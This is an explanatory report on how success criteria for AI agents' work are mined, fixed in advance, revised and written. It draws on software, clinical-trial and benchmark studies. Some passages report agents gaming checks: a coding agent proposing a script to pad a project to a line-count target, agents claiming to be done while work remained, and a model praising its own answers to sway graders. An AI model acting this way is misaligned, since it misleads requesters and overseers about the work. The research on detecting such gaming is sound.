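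Ammons and colleagues then had an expert build up the collection one program at a time. The miner learned a rule from the first program, and the expert examined each later program that violated the current rule. If the program was correct, the expert added its record and the miner produced a broader rule. The final automaton closely matched the written documentation, but the expert had to inspect 12 of the 16 programs because the records alone could not show why each one violated the rule. Six of the violations occurred only because the mined rule was still too narrow. Of the five programs that broke the documented rule, two had bugs and three used the selection for a different purpose, which the documentation had failed to allow for.

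### How many mined rules are false?

Gabel and Su (2012), in *Testing Mined Specifications*, tested whether programs need the rules that miners find. If a mined rule required one operation to come before another, their tool delayed the first operation until after the second and ran the program's tests. If the tests still passed, the program apparently didn't need the rule. They applied this to 7,848 rules from ten Java applications:

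| Result | Rules | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The program broke the rule and still passed its tests | 4,303 | 55% |
| The program crashed soon after the delay began, before the tool could test the order | 1,845 | 24% |
| The tool found no way to break the rule | 963 | 12% |
| Breaking the rule caused a failure, so the rule is probably real | 737 | 9% |

One unnecessary rule specified the order in which a program set two independent properties of a file. A necessary rule required a search engine to save changes to its index before closing it. Breaking that rule corrupted the index without causing a crash, so a programmer could easily have missed the damage.

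Gabel and Su had switched off the miner's usual filters, so the 55% is not the error rate of a finished mining tool. Their method also depends on the tests, which in effect supplied the success criterion that the miner lacked. If the tests don't detect the damage from breaking a real rule, the rule looks unnecessary, although the researchers found no such mistake in a sample of 25 rejected rules.

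Using false rules to look for bugs wastes people's time. Legunsen, Al Awar and colleagues, in *How Effective are Existing Java API Specifications for Finding Bugs*, checked 200 open-source projects against 17 mined rules and 182 that people had written from documentation. They inspected a sample of 200 violations of the mined rules and judged 97.89% to be false alarms. The handwritten rules did somewhat better, but 82.81% of the 652 violations inspected were still false alarms. Only 3 of the 17 mined rules and 11 of the 182 handwritten ones led to a real bug. Still, developers fixed or accepted 76 of the 95 bugs that the researchers reported.

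### The limit of correct examples

Larger collections make accidental rules less likely, but correct examples alone are not enough in general. Ammons and colleagues explain this with a result E. Mark Gold proved in 1967. In Gold's setting, a learner receives correct examples one at a time and guesses the rule after each one. It succeeds if its guess eventually becomes right and never changes.

Suppose each example is an agent's run that searches the web once and then opens some pages, and no run so far has opened more than three. Every example fits both the rule "at most three pages" and the rule "any number of pages". If the learner guesses "any number" and the true limit is three, no correct run will ever contradict it. If it guesses "at most three" and there is no limit, it must change its guess when a run opens four pages, again when one opens five, and so on. Gold showed that no learner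 can avoid this dilemma for all the rules that automata can express.

Another correct example can therefore show that a criterion is too strict, but never that it is too weak. To find that a criterion is too weak, a learner needs other information, such as a run that someone rejected for opening a fourth page. Ammons and colleagues instead used how often each pattern occurred, which lets a learner treat rare behaviour as probable error. Even then, no efficient method is guaranteed to find a good approximation in every case, and theirs had no such guarantee.

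### Whose records?

If the records come from the agent under judgement, its most common behaviour becomes the standard. An agent that always merges contacts by email address would produce finished lists without shared addresses, and a miner would turn that into a rule. The agent's next faulty list would then pass. Other records contain information that the agent's own runs lack:

| Records | What a miner could learn about the contact list | Main weakness |
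|---|---|---|
| The agent's earlier merges | Finished lists never repeat an email address | The rule repeats the agent's error |
| The secretary's earlier merges | Relatives with a shared address keep separate records | Some of the lists must include such relatives |
| Lists that the club rejected | A list like the one with 925 records is unacceptable | The rejection alone doesn't identify the fault |
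| Corrections from users | Two people with one address are a married couple | Users correct only the errors they notice |

The conversations in which developers challenged agents' claims about their code are records of the last kind. They show what the developer considered wrong and often why.

The code around a function can also provide evidence of what the function requires. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Agentic Model Checking* that an agent inferring a function's requirements from its code alone can mistake an error for the intended behaviour, so their system also looks at how the rest of the program calls the function. In one example, a function reads four bytes of memory without checking that they are available. The agent first proposes that the function needs only a valid-looking address. A model checker then finds that the function would read past the end of the data if fewer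 than four bytes were readable. The program's callers always check the length first, so the agent strengthens the requirement to four readable bytes.

The callers' checks are evidence of what the function was supposed to receive. They don't show what should happen when outside software calls the function, which Sun and colleagues treat as a separate question about the intended interface. The evidence is weaker if one agent wrote both the function and its callers, since the same misunderstanding may appear in both.

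### Rules from the agent's instructions

*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) presents AgentPex, which extracts rules from an agent's standing instructions and tool descriptions rather than learning them from the agent's behaviour. A language model, GPT-5 mini, looks for explicit requirements, such as an order of steps, a forbidden sequence of tool calls or a limit on what the agent may tell a customer. For the airline tasks in tau2-bench, the customer-service test, it produced 68 rules about the agent's output and 36 about the order of its steps. The model also reads the user's task and predicts a plan and a final state. It then scores each run from 0 to 100 against the rules and predictions.

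In one run, a customer with seven flight reservations wanted to cancel two that clashed with others. The agent cancelled the right ones, so tau2-bench gave it full marks, but AgentPex gave it 85. The agent had sent the customer messages in the same step as tool calls, which its instructions prohibited, and had broken a rule against subjective comments by saying the new itinerary "makes more sense". It had also failed to look up the reservations again after cancelling them.

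Sharma and colleagues found at least one procedural violation in 48 of the 58 runs (83%) by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that received full marks on tau2-bench. Many violations were minor, such as sending a message together with a tool call, which accounted for 449 of the 723 violations they counted for that model. More seriously, in seven cases o4-mini changed a customer's account without first verifying the customer's identity, a failure that a check of the final database could miss.

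Following the rules only roughly predicted success. The score for the output rules averaged 56.9 in failed runs and 70.2 in successful ones. Its AUROC for detecting failure was 0.680 (guessing gives 0.5), and with a cut-off of 65 it flagged 48% of the failures. Sharma and colleagues conclude that AgentPex can't replace handwritten checks of the outcome, partly because the conversation doesn't always reveal errors in the database.

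AgentPex can therefore give evidence that an agent followed its written instructions, but someone has to confirm that the extracted rules match those instructions. In a small check of ten rules, the instructions fully supported nine, and one omitted a condition. Translating rules into a formal language is riskier. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reports that on one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language had the right meaning. AgentPex keeps its rules in ordinary language, so those figures don't measure its errors.

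A person also has to decide which rules are binding. One instruction required the agent to use a calculator tool, but the agent sometimes did simple sums itself. That might be harmless when adding two prices but unacceptable in an audited process. The predicted plan needs particular care because its steps are ones a model predicted. The step of looking up the cancelled reservations again came from such a plan. It is sensible, but an agent that skips it hasn't necessarily disobeyed an instruction.

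### Automata from agents' runs

In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) learned from behaviour, using twelve public collections of agents' runs. Their method reduces each message or action to a label, such as "search" or "edit", and creates one state for each label plus a starting state. An arrow runs from one state to another if the second label directly followed the first in the records, but the method drops most arrows that occurred only once. The resulting automata had just 7 to 43 states, because agents work with a limited set of tools.

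The automata followed at least 99.7% of the steps, on average, in new runs from the same collections. They also rejected at least 99.9% of runs whose steps the researchers had shuffled, so they did not accept every sequence. But whether a run fitted the automaton predicted its success no better than chance (AUROC of about 0.50). The collections included failed runs as well as successful ones, and an agent can fail while taking steps in an ordinary order.

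Predictions improved greatly when Cho and colleagues added the outcome of each run. They trained a classifier on these outcomes together with details such as how often a run visited each state, how many errors occurred there and how unusual its steps were. Its AUROC on new runs reached 0.941 for the telecoms tasks in tau2-bench and 0.799 for SWE-agent, a collection of programming runs. In most of these collections, the outcomes came from the benchmarks' own success criteria, so the classifier learned to predict whether a run met existing criteria, and any faults in those criteria would affect its predictions.

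The researchers also tried to spot failing SWE-agent runs before they finished. A simple monitor that checked for repeated cycles and other signs achieved an F1 score of 0.904 after an average of 32% of the run. F1 combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct. Since 84.3% of the runs failed, flagging every run would have scored 0.914. A fairer measure is AUROC, which shows how well the automaton's features ranked failing runs above successful ones. Early in the runs, it was 0.66. This ranking could help a requester choose which runs to inspect, but it is too weak to use for rejecting them.

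Learning from several agents doesn't necessarily provide an independent standard either. In tau2-bench, one automaton built from the runs of four models fitted each model perfectly. Cho and colleagues take this as evidence that the tools and tasks shape the order of steps more than the model does. But a habit all four models share would also become part of the automaton.

The automaton also tracks only the latest step. It can show that deleting files directly after making a backup is normal, but it can't express the rule that a backup must come at some point before any deletion. AgentPex can check such a rule if the instructions contain it.

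A mined automaton can show that a run is unusual, and a classifier trained on outcomes can estimate its risk of failure, but neither shows that the work meets the request. Someone who knows the purpose of the work has to approve a mined rule before it becomes a success criterion. Gabel and Su point out that a program that breaks a rule and still works is easier to inspect than the rule alone. The club secretary might readily approve "no two records share an email address", but would probably object after seeing it reject a list because a married couple with separate records shares one address.

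## Should success criteria be fixed before the work begins?

A criterion written before the work begins can't be fitted to the result. If the club secretary has already written that each original combination of name and birth date must appear exactly once, an agent that returns the list of 925 records has failed, whatever else is true of the list. Without a written criterion, the agent can notice afterward that no two records share an email address and present that as the test the list had to pass.

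Choosing a criterion afterwards can also make luck look like success. Suppose a drug has no effect, and researchers measure 20 independent outcomes, each with a 5% probability of showing a benefit by chance. The probability that at least one shows a benefit is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). If the researchers report only that outcome, every figure they publish may be correct. If they had to name a single outcome beforehand, the probability of a false benefit would be 5%.

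A criterion fixed early can still be a bad one. If the secretary had written "at least 900 records" in advance, the faulty list would have passed.

### What happened in clinical trials

Laws in many countries require medical researchers to list the outcomes a trial will measure in a public, dated register before the trial starts. The CONSORT guidelines on reporting trials, which 585 journals endorse, allow later changes as long as researchers declare and explain them in the published report.

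To check how well this works, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, compared the reports of all 67 trials published in five leading medical journals over six weeks in late 2015 with each trial's protocol or register entry from before the trial began. They counted declared changes as correct reporting.

| Type of outcome | Named in advance | Reported | Unreported |
|---|---|---|---|
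| Primary (the trial's main measures) | 97 | 78 | 19 |
| Secondary | 818 | 451 | 367 |
| Total | 915 | 529 | 386 |

In their reports, authors also added 365 outcomes without declaring them as new, an average of 5.4 per trial. They declared only 13.7% of the outcomes they added. *Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)* cites a slightly lower, earlier count from the same project, with 354 outcomes unreported and 357 silently added.

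The project did not judge whether the changes altered any trial's conclusions. Goldacre and colleagues cite a review of earlier research that included eight studies of how switching outcomes affected statistical significance. In those studies, switching favoured significant results in half the trials.

The team wrote to the journals about the 58 trials with undeclared discrepancies, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter the team sent them. *JAMA*'s editors thought inaccurate register entries were mainly a matter for the people who oversee the registers. The *New England Journal*'s editors cited a lack of space and wrote that interested readers could compare the documents themselves, which took Goldacre and colleagues one to seven hours per trial.

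Editors at *Annals of Internal Medicine* raised the more substantial objection that outcomes chosen in advance can turn out to be poor or wrong, and that pre-specification is "not an altar at which to worship". This is a good reason to allow changes as long as they are disclosed.

In a companion paper, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) analysed the public replies from 20 teams of trial authors. Across all 58 trials, only eight teams clearly acknowledged a specific discrepancy, and one trial received a correction. Some authors blamed word limits, and some argued that the changes didn't affect the main result. One team replied that it had fixed its outcomes before unblinding, when researchers learn which patients received which treatment.

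In clinical trials, fixing outcomes before unblinding makes it harder to pick the ones that favour a treatment, although CONSORT still requires trial reports to declare any change to outcomes made after the trial starts. An agent isn't blinded to its own results as it works, so a criterion it writes halfway through a task may already fit them.

The registers allowed outsiders to find changes to a study's outcomes, although they did not stop researchers from making them. A dated list of criteria would likewise expose changes to an agent's criteria, if someone compares the list with the final report.

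### Writing criteria before the code

Some software teams now do something similar with agents in specification-driven development, writing down what a program must do before an agent writes any code. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (Díaz, Gayoso and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an invented payment service that issues refunds. Software may send the same request more than once, for example after losing its connection, so each request carries a key that identifies repeats. The criterion is that the service issues exactly one refund, however many times it receives the request with the same key. A developer or agent can turn this into a test that sends the same request twice and checks that the accounts show only one refund.

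In the example, three agents each write a version of the feature. One version issues a refund if it finds no existing one. If two requests arrive almost together, it may find no refund for either and issue two. Díaz and colleagues point out that a reviewer can reject this version because the specification requires exactly one refund, but that all three would look equally plausible if the request had been only "add refunds".

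The test might still miss the fault if it sends the second request after the first has finished, because the faulty version then finds the existing refund and passes. A test can therefore check less than the criterion requires, even if someone wrote the criterion before the work began.

Díaz and colleagues also propose that when the code and the specification disagree, the team must openly change one or the other. The researchers present their approach as a first step that needs testing.

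For *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development*, Claudino, Xing and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 practitioners about 40 practices for writing specifications. Thirteen agreed that a specification should state completion conditions, and 12 agreed that it should state how to check each requirement. One practitioner described agents that stopped and said they had finished while work remained. Another said an agent might report 780 passing tests, but this meant little to someone who didn't know what the tests covered. The same practitioner saw less need to put numbers on requirements, because "now the AI figures this out".

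Claudino and colleagues also scored the specifications of open-source projects. In the top-scoring third of projects, 11.8% of saved code changes were bug fixes, compared with 20.4% in the bottom third. This doesn't show that better specifications prevented bugs, because the top projects also had more contributors (a median of 12.5, compared with 3) and the number of bugs per line of code differed little between the two groups. The score also covered ten qualities, only one of which was whether someone could verify the requirements.

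A measurable criterion can still be weak. One example is a minimum of 80% code coverage, which the framework gives as an example of a verifiable requirement.

### Freezing the requirement and adapting the test

A test written in advance can be too strict if it assumes how the agent will build the program. Bai, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *3D GameDev Arena*, avoid this by fixing the requirements first and writing the tests later. In their benchmark, agents build 108 browser games from written specifications. A separate agent derives the acceptance criteria from the rest of the specification before any game exists. A model then splits each criterion into smaller items and freezes them before it receives any code, much as OS-Helix froze the conditions for its training tasks.

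The test code can't be written until the game is built, because every agent organises its game differently. If a specification sets how long an attack takes to start, one game may store that duration directly, while another may record only when the attack begins and when it lands. Test writers can adapt to either design, but they must take the expected value from the specification, not from the game's own output. A reviewer may correct the tests once but can't change the game or the criteria.

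Criteria fixed in advance can still leave out something important. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 tied on these tests, but when people compared games without knowing which agent had built them, Astra's estimated win rate was more than twice Kimi K3's. The tests covered the rules of the games, but players cared about more than the rules. The researchers had planned for this by measuring players' preferences separately.

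The criteria should also specify in advance which requirements are essential. An application might let users search, filter and edit records but lose their changes when they reload the page. It would meet most of its criteria and still be useless. A developer who wanted to accept the work could decide, after seeing the result, that saving changes was a minor requirement.

*JoyFrontBench* (Qiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets its success criteria in "acceptance contracts" before any agent starts, and the agents can't see them. The contracts specify which tasks are central to the user's goal and which criteria are mandatory. A central task passes only if the application meets all of the task's mandatory criteria and at least 80% of the task's criteria overall. The application succeeds only if every central task passes in the same run.

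On 70 test problems, five models achieved an average task score of 87.69%, but only 51.52% of their applications succeeded. In a separate set of 30 problems, about a third of the failed applications had task scores of at least 90%. Qiao and colleagues used this set to choose the 80% threshold, then fixed it before the main test. A requester could similarly try draft criteria on a few old jobs before applying them to new work.

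Neither benchmark compared frozen criteria with criteria chosen afterwards, so the results don't show how much freezing them helped. The closest evidence is the earlier finding that models' tests detect more faults when the models haven't seen the faulty code. This suggests that what matters is whether the person or model writing the criteria has seen the work. Someone who hasn't seen it could still write a useful criterion after the agent has finished.

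### Criteria that change during grading

People often can't state all their criteria until they have seen some results. Shankar and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine practitioners build automatic checks for a language model that was asked to pick out up to three well-known people, places or other entities from a tweet and describe each one. The participants chose criteria and graded outputs as good or bad, and a tool called EvalGen looked for checks that matched their grades.

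Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants, for example, began by rejecting any output that included an entity that wasn't a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. One participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

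Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. They doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, because participants were adapting them to the outputs they saw. They compare the participants to teachers who revise a marking scheme as they discover common mistakes, and suggest regrading earlier outputs after the criteria change.

Adding a criterion and relaxing one carry different risks. Adding a criterion for a newly discovered fault makes it harder to accept bad work, whereas relaxing one, such as by changing "all" to "most", makes it easier. The relaxed criterion may correct a rule that was too strict, or it may excuse a fault that the model keeps making. Someone has to go back to the purpose of the task to judge which, because the outputs alone aren't enough to tell.

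In a later study, *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024) asked experts and ordinary users in nutrition and mathematics teaching to write criteria for judging a model's answer, first after reading only the prompt and again after reading the answer. Five language models did the same. All three groups changed their criteria after seeing the answer, and the new criteria tended to describe features the answer already had. Experts also wrote criteria in response to errors in the answer, and ordinary users in response to gaps in it, but the models did neither. Szymanski and colleagues warn that relying on models alone to write the criteria could therefore reinforce an answer's faults.

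Some changes in judgement may not reflect new criteria. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers rate research ideas in two rounds, usually a few weeks apart, and included one idea in both rounds without telling them. The two ratings of that idea agreed only moderately, with a reliability of 0.59 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The average rating rose by 0.44 points out of 10, which could be chance, and the weight the researchers gave to qualities such as originality and clarity stayed stable. An individual's rating had to move by about 4.4 points before Zhang and colleagues could confidently call it a real change of opinion.

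They also tuned an automatic system to the first round of ratings and used it to choose ideas for the second. The apparent improvement disappeared once they corrected for how the repeated idea's ratings had changed. A requester can likewise regrade a few unchanged pieces of work before concluding that an agent has improved.

Criteria added later can also produce better work. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) trained a model on answers scored against criteria people had written in advance. Such criteria miss faults that appear only during training. In one known example, a model learns to praise its own answer with phrases such as "the following advice is the most relevant", which can persuade a grader that the answer is relevant.

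At each step of training, Rezaei and colleagues had another model compare new answers with ones from an earlier version and turn important differences into extra criteria, used alongside the original ones. This improved results by up to 8% over training with the original criteria alone. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) warns that when criteria keep changing, a higher score may reflect the new standard instead of better work. Rezaei and colleagues avoided this problem by testing the models on fixed criteria that included none of the additions.

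Revising the criteria can also help with judging agents' runs. In *SkillCoach* (2026), revised criteria covered about 84% of the key points in human-prepared references, up from about 72% for the first version. A model judged the coverage.

### How to change criteria without hiding it

These findings support fixing criteria before the work starts while leaving an open way to change them. A requester could do this in four steps:

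1. Before the agent starts, record the criteria with a date, say which are essential, and mark any points that remain undecided. Store them where the agent can't edit them.
2. Let the agent propose amendments and give reasons, but have someone else approve them.
3. Report the result under both the original and the amended criteria.
4. Recheck earlier work under the amended criteria, including work that failed.

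Suppose the contact list includes a Jon Reed and a John Reed with the same birth date and phone number. The original criterion requires the finished list to keep both, because the names differ. The agent could propose treating them as one person, and the secretary, who knows John Reed, would probably agree. The report would then state that the list fails the original criterion because it is missing one combination of name and birth date, but passes the amended one.

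If the agent instead proposed counting everyone with the same email address as one person, the report would show that 15 combinations were missing under the original criterion, and the secretary would have good reason to refuse the amendment. Without the original result, the amendment might look like another minor cleanup.

Rechecking earlier work matters when a new criterion covers a fault that nobody had looked for before. If the secretary adds a criterion because the latest merge lost people's emergency phone numbers, lists that the club accepted months ago may be missing numbers too.

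Researchers have tested some of these steps more than others. *COMPare* shows that outsiders can use dated criteria to detect changes, but that authors often fail to declare those changes even when guidelines require it. An agent's software could enforce the third step by blocking any report that doesn't include both results. Goldacre and colleagues followed the rule in their own study by declaring the two outcomes they added after writing its protocol.

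There is less evidence for having someone else approve the criteria and for rechecking. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) describes both steps in a study of models that decide which papers belong in a literature review. One author rewrote unclear criteria for the seven reviews that were hardest for the models, a second author checked the changes, and the team reran eight models on 448 papers from its earlier sample. This shows that both steps are practical, but not that a second person's approval leads to better criteria than one person would write alone.

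None of these studies tests the four steps together on agents' work. A trial could give the same tasks to three groups: one in which nobody may change the criteria, one in which the agent may change them freely, and one that follows the four steps. People who had seen neither the criteria nor the agents' reports would then judge whether each result met the request. The trial should also record how long the requesters spent on amendments, because a procedure that takes longer than checking the work directly would save them no time.

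## Who should write the success criteria?

The club secretary knows which members are married to each other but may never have written a test. The agent can write a test in seconds but doesn't have that information. A good criterion needs both, and its author should have no reason to want a lenient one. The five likely authors differ in these respects:

| Author | What they know | What they gain from a lenient criterion | Main cost |
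|---|---|---|---|
| Requester | What the work is for, but often not the difficult cases | Little, beyond finishing sooner | Their own time |
| Agent doing the work | The cases that came up during the work | A pass | Little to produce, but someone has to look for leniency |
| Second agent | Much the same as the first agent | Nothing, unless its reward depends on the work passing | Another run |
| Domain experts | Requirements that requesters leave unstated | Little, unless they depend on whoever did the work | Expensive and slow |
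| Outside body | Rules that apply to many requesters | Little, unless the people it judges also fund it | Slow, and not fitted to any one job |

### Asking the requester about examples

Requesters often find it hard to state a general rule but easy to say whether a particular result is right. *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) presents TiCoder, a tool that applies this idea by having a model write tests that the user only has to accept or reject.

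In one example, a user asks for a function that returns true if a text contains sequences of lowercase letters joined with an underscore. The model writes several candidate programs and several tests, and TiCoder runs every test on every candidate. It then asks the user whether, for instance, "aa_bb_cc" should return true. A user who wanted exactly two sequences says no, and TiCoder discards every candidate that returns true for that text. If the user says yes, it keeps only those candidates. If the user answers that the function doesn't need to handle this input, TiCoder discards nothing.

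TiCoder first asks the user about the test that divides the candidates most evenly, because an even split removes half of them whichever answer the user gives. It scores each test by dividing the size of the smaller group by the size of the larger, so a split of five and five scores 1 and a split of nine and one scores 0.11.

Suppose four of eight candidate scripts for the contact list merge records by email address, and the other four merge them by name and birth date. The best question to ask the secretary would be whether two people who share an email address but have different names and birth dates should both stay on the list. The secretary could answer immediately, without defining a duplicate.

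Fakhoury and colleagues tested the idea with 15 programmers, six from industry and nine from academia. Each did three short tasks, in which they had to pick the correct program from up to five suggestions or say that none was correct. For one task they saw only the suggestions. For another they first accepted or rejected two tests, and for the third they supplied the expected outputs of two tests.

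| Measure | Suggestions only | Accept or reject tests | Supply expected outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Average time | 328 seconds | 284 seconds | 254 seconds |
| Reported mental effort (0–100) | 45 | 28 | 30 |

The rise from 40% to 84% and both reductions in effort were statistically significant, but the rise to 64% and the differences in time were not. Each percentage is based on about 15 judgements. The researchers also picked tests that exposed one or two of the wrong suggestions, so a tool that asked less useful questions would help less.

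Accepting an answer can be easier than supplying it. In one task, a function had to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0, so the answer for the list 1, 2, 4, 6 was 0. Everyone who saw a test with the answer 0 accepted it, but half of those who had to supply the answer wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues warn that people might also have accepted 3 if the model had proposed it. Such a mistake makes TiCoder discard every correct program.

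The first paper on TiCoder, *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022), used only simulated users. Fakhoury and colleagues also ran a larger simulation, using a reference solution to answer the questions. Within five questions, the models' chance of producing a correct program on the first attempt rose by an average of about 46 percentage points. Real requesters would probably gain less. *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a reference solution settles questions that a user may find ambiguous.

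It is also unclear how many questions a requester will tolerate. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025) proposes comparing two methods, asking the requester a few targeted questions and having them approve every test. The comparison would weigh the interruptions against the wrong expectations that each method misses.

TiCoder can narrow the choice only where its candidates behave differently. If all eight scripts merged records by email address, a test about relatives would get the same result from all of them and score 0, so there would be no reason to show it to the secretary.

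### Letting the agent draft the specification

Approving a specification written by the agent takes even less effort. In *Is This Code Mine?*, Pinto, Freitas and Ribeiro (2026) studied a university course in which 18 pairs of students had one week to build an application of at least 100,000 lines with coding agents. Each part of the application needed a dated specification with acceptance criteria before any code was written. Students also had to label every saved change with the agent that produced it.

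Agents added 191 of the 277 specifications (69%), in one case after being prompted only with "you can write the spec". Students declared three as handwritten. The other 83 had no declared author, but agents wrote at least four of them.

The agents' specifications were more complete in form. Acceptance criteria appeared in 91% of them and 73% of the undeclared ones, and the median lengths were 677 and 197 words. One project accounts for much of the gap in acceptance criteria, because 13 of its 17 specifications were eight-word placeholders that nobody filled in. If all 13 were among the undeclared ones, leaving them out would raise the 73% to about 87%. Pinto and colleagues identified acceptance criteria by looking for headings and lists, which can't show whether the criteria were good.

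Of the 33 students who answered a survey, only 33% agreed that the specification was truly theirs, and 48% agreed that it described the system they wanted. In addition, 55% said they couldn't modify the code without the agent. The typical student claimed credit for half of the project's ideas but a fifth of its code.

Students' sense of owning the specification and application had almost no correlation with the share of specifications that agents had written (−0.13), and a modest correlation with how much of the generated code the students had read (0.36). Reading and deciding may matter more than typing to students' sense of ownership. The evidence is weak because the sample is small, both members of a pair share the same figure for the agent's contribution, and the researchers tested many correlations without correcting for chance findings.

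Students who felt like owners may still have been unable to defend a criterion, and the survey didn't test whether they could. Students edited only 12% of the specifications after coding began. Either the drafts needed few corrections or students rarely went back to them. One student described tests that kept passing while parts of the specification hadn't been built.

The instructors had written a weak criterion of their own, the 100,000-line target. Three teams reached it, all by generating code that their applications never used. One student asked an agent how to get to 100,000 lines, and the agent proposed a script to generate them. The finished project had 137,733 lines, of which 742 belonged to the working application. In another team, an agent warned that adding files only to reach the target would be deceptive. The team added them anyway, and also rewrote the project's history so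 that its specifications appeared to predate the code. The change was visible in the hosting service's activity log, which is a reason to store the dates of criteria where neither the agent nor its users can edit them.

### Would a second agent notice what the first one missed?

A second agent that hasn't seen the finished work can't fit the criteria to it. Models can also write useful criteria. Lahiri describes an experiment in which models wrote conditions from descriptions of Java code, and those conditions caught one in eight real bugs. Second agents can be too strict, as VerifierBench showed, but a more basic problem is that they may overlook the same things as the first agent.

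Software engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, and the system uses the majority output. If three programs each fail on one input in 1,000, and their failures are independent, at least two will fail on about three inputs in a million.

In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently (*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*). They had 27 programmers from two universities separately write versions of a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. On a million random inputs, the programs failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Most of the shared failures came from a few kinds of fault, especially in difficult geometric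 calculations.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with the original specification and 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language. Forty-eight of the resulting programs passed the first 200 tests. On a million further inputs, two or more of these programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 times expected if they had failed independently. Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to ambiguous or especially hard passages in the specification.

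Voting still reduced failures. A single program failed on an average of 387 of the million inputs, while a group of three failed on 131. More than two thirds of the possible groups of three had no failures. A second agent can therefore be worth adding even if it shares some of the first one's errors, but it gives little protection against a badly worded request that misleads both.

Using a different model helps more than using another copy of the same one. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. To estimate how many failures two programs should share by chance, they multiplied the programs' failure counts and divided by the number of tests. Two programs that each fail 10 of 100 tests should share one failure, and sharing many more suggests a common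 cause.

Voting among five programs raised the average success rate from 88% to 91%. This was 44% of the improvement that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently, and that share fell below 30% when all the programs came from one model. Even programs that failed different tests often contained the same underlying fault.

Models that judge work share errors as well. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.391 between the errors of nine models. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

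9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

All nine model judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, though independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Unanimous agreement among the models is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among nine independent judges.

Better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined pairs drawn from 71 models that had answered the same multiple-choice questions. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

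Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the standard for marking the others. The marking model overrated less accurate models, because it counted errors they shared with it as correct. It underrated models more accurate than itself, because it marked their correct answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, but the vote often did not select the correct answer.

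A person may add more than another model would. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that three models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77 on 568 forecasting questions, while correlations between human forecasters typically fall between 0.1 and 0.3. By the formula above, the three models are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters, and three people with a correlation of 0.2 would be worth about 2.1.

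In these experiments, models wrote code, answered questions, judged answers or made forecasts. They didn't write success criteria, so the experiments don't show how often two agents would leave out the same requirement.

### What experts add

Some evidence on missing requirements comes from maintainers of large software projects. *SLR-Eval* (2026) uses 58 design proposals from seven open-source projects, including Linux and Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across many computers. Agents read each original proposal and the project's code, then had to find flaws in the proposal and suggest changes. The researchers compared the agents' answers with 1,726 criteria drawn from reviews by maintainers and other experts.

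The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 0.447 out of 1, and 35.6% of the criteria were not met by any of the 23 agents. If each agent had an independent one-in-five chance of meeting each criterion, all 23 would miss only about 0.6% of them. Shared blind spots explain only part of the difference, because some criteria are hard for any outsider to guess. The agents also got no credit for finding real flaws that the reviewers hadn't raised.

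One Kubernetes proposal concerned groups of programs that can run only if every program in the group has a processor. Reviewers saw that Kubernetes would still hand out processors one at a time, so two groups of four could each take two of the four available processors and wait for each other until one timed out. They also objected to letting each application choose how long it would wait, because Kubernetes leaves control of shared resources to administrators. An agent could find the first flaw by working through the proposal, but it would need to know the project's principles to raise the second objection.

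This knowledge takes a lot of time and effort to acquire. The reviewers had worked on their projects for an average of 4.3 years, and a typical discussion contained 94 comments from 15 people.

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EverydayBench*, used a more structured way of finding unstated requirements. Their 77 tasks include choosing products, planning trips and preparing documents. At least three curators worked on each task and had to agree at every step:

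1. They listed what the request asked for, along with what the user would reasonably expect without saying so. Someone moving from Florida to Minnesota, for example, would need advice on preparing for cold weather.
2. They decided how to check each criterion. A program can check arithmetic and file structure, a model can compare factual claims with the web pages the agent cites, and a judge model has to assess qualities such as how well a recommendation weighs the user's options.
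3. They grouped the criteria by the parts of the finished work and described what poor, partial and full success would look like for each part.
4. They tried the criteria on good and bad sample results, then revised them until valid alternatives passed and known faults lost points.

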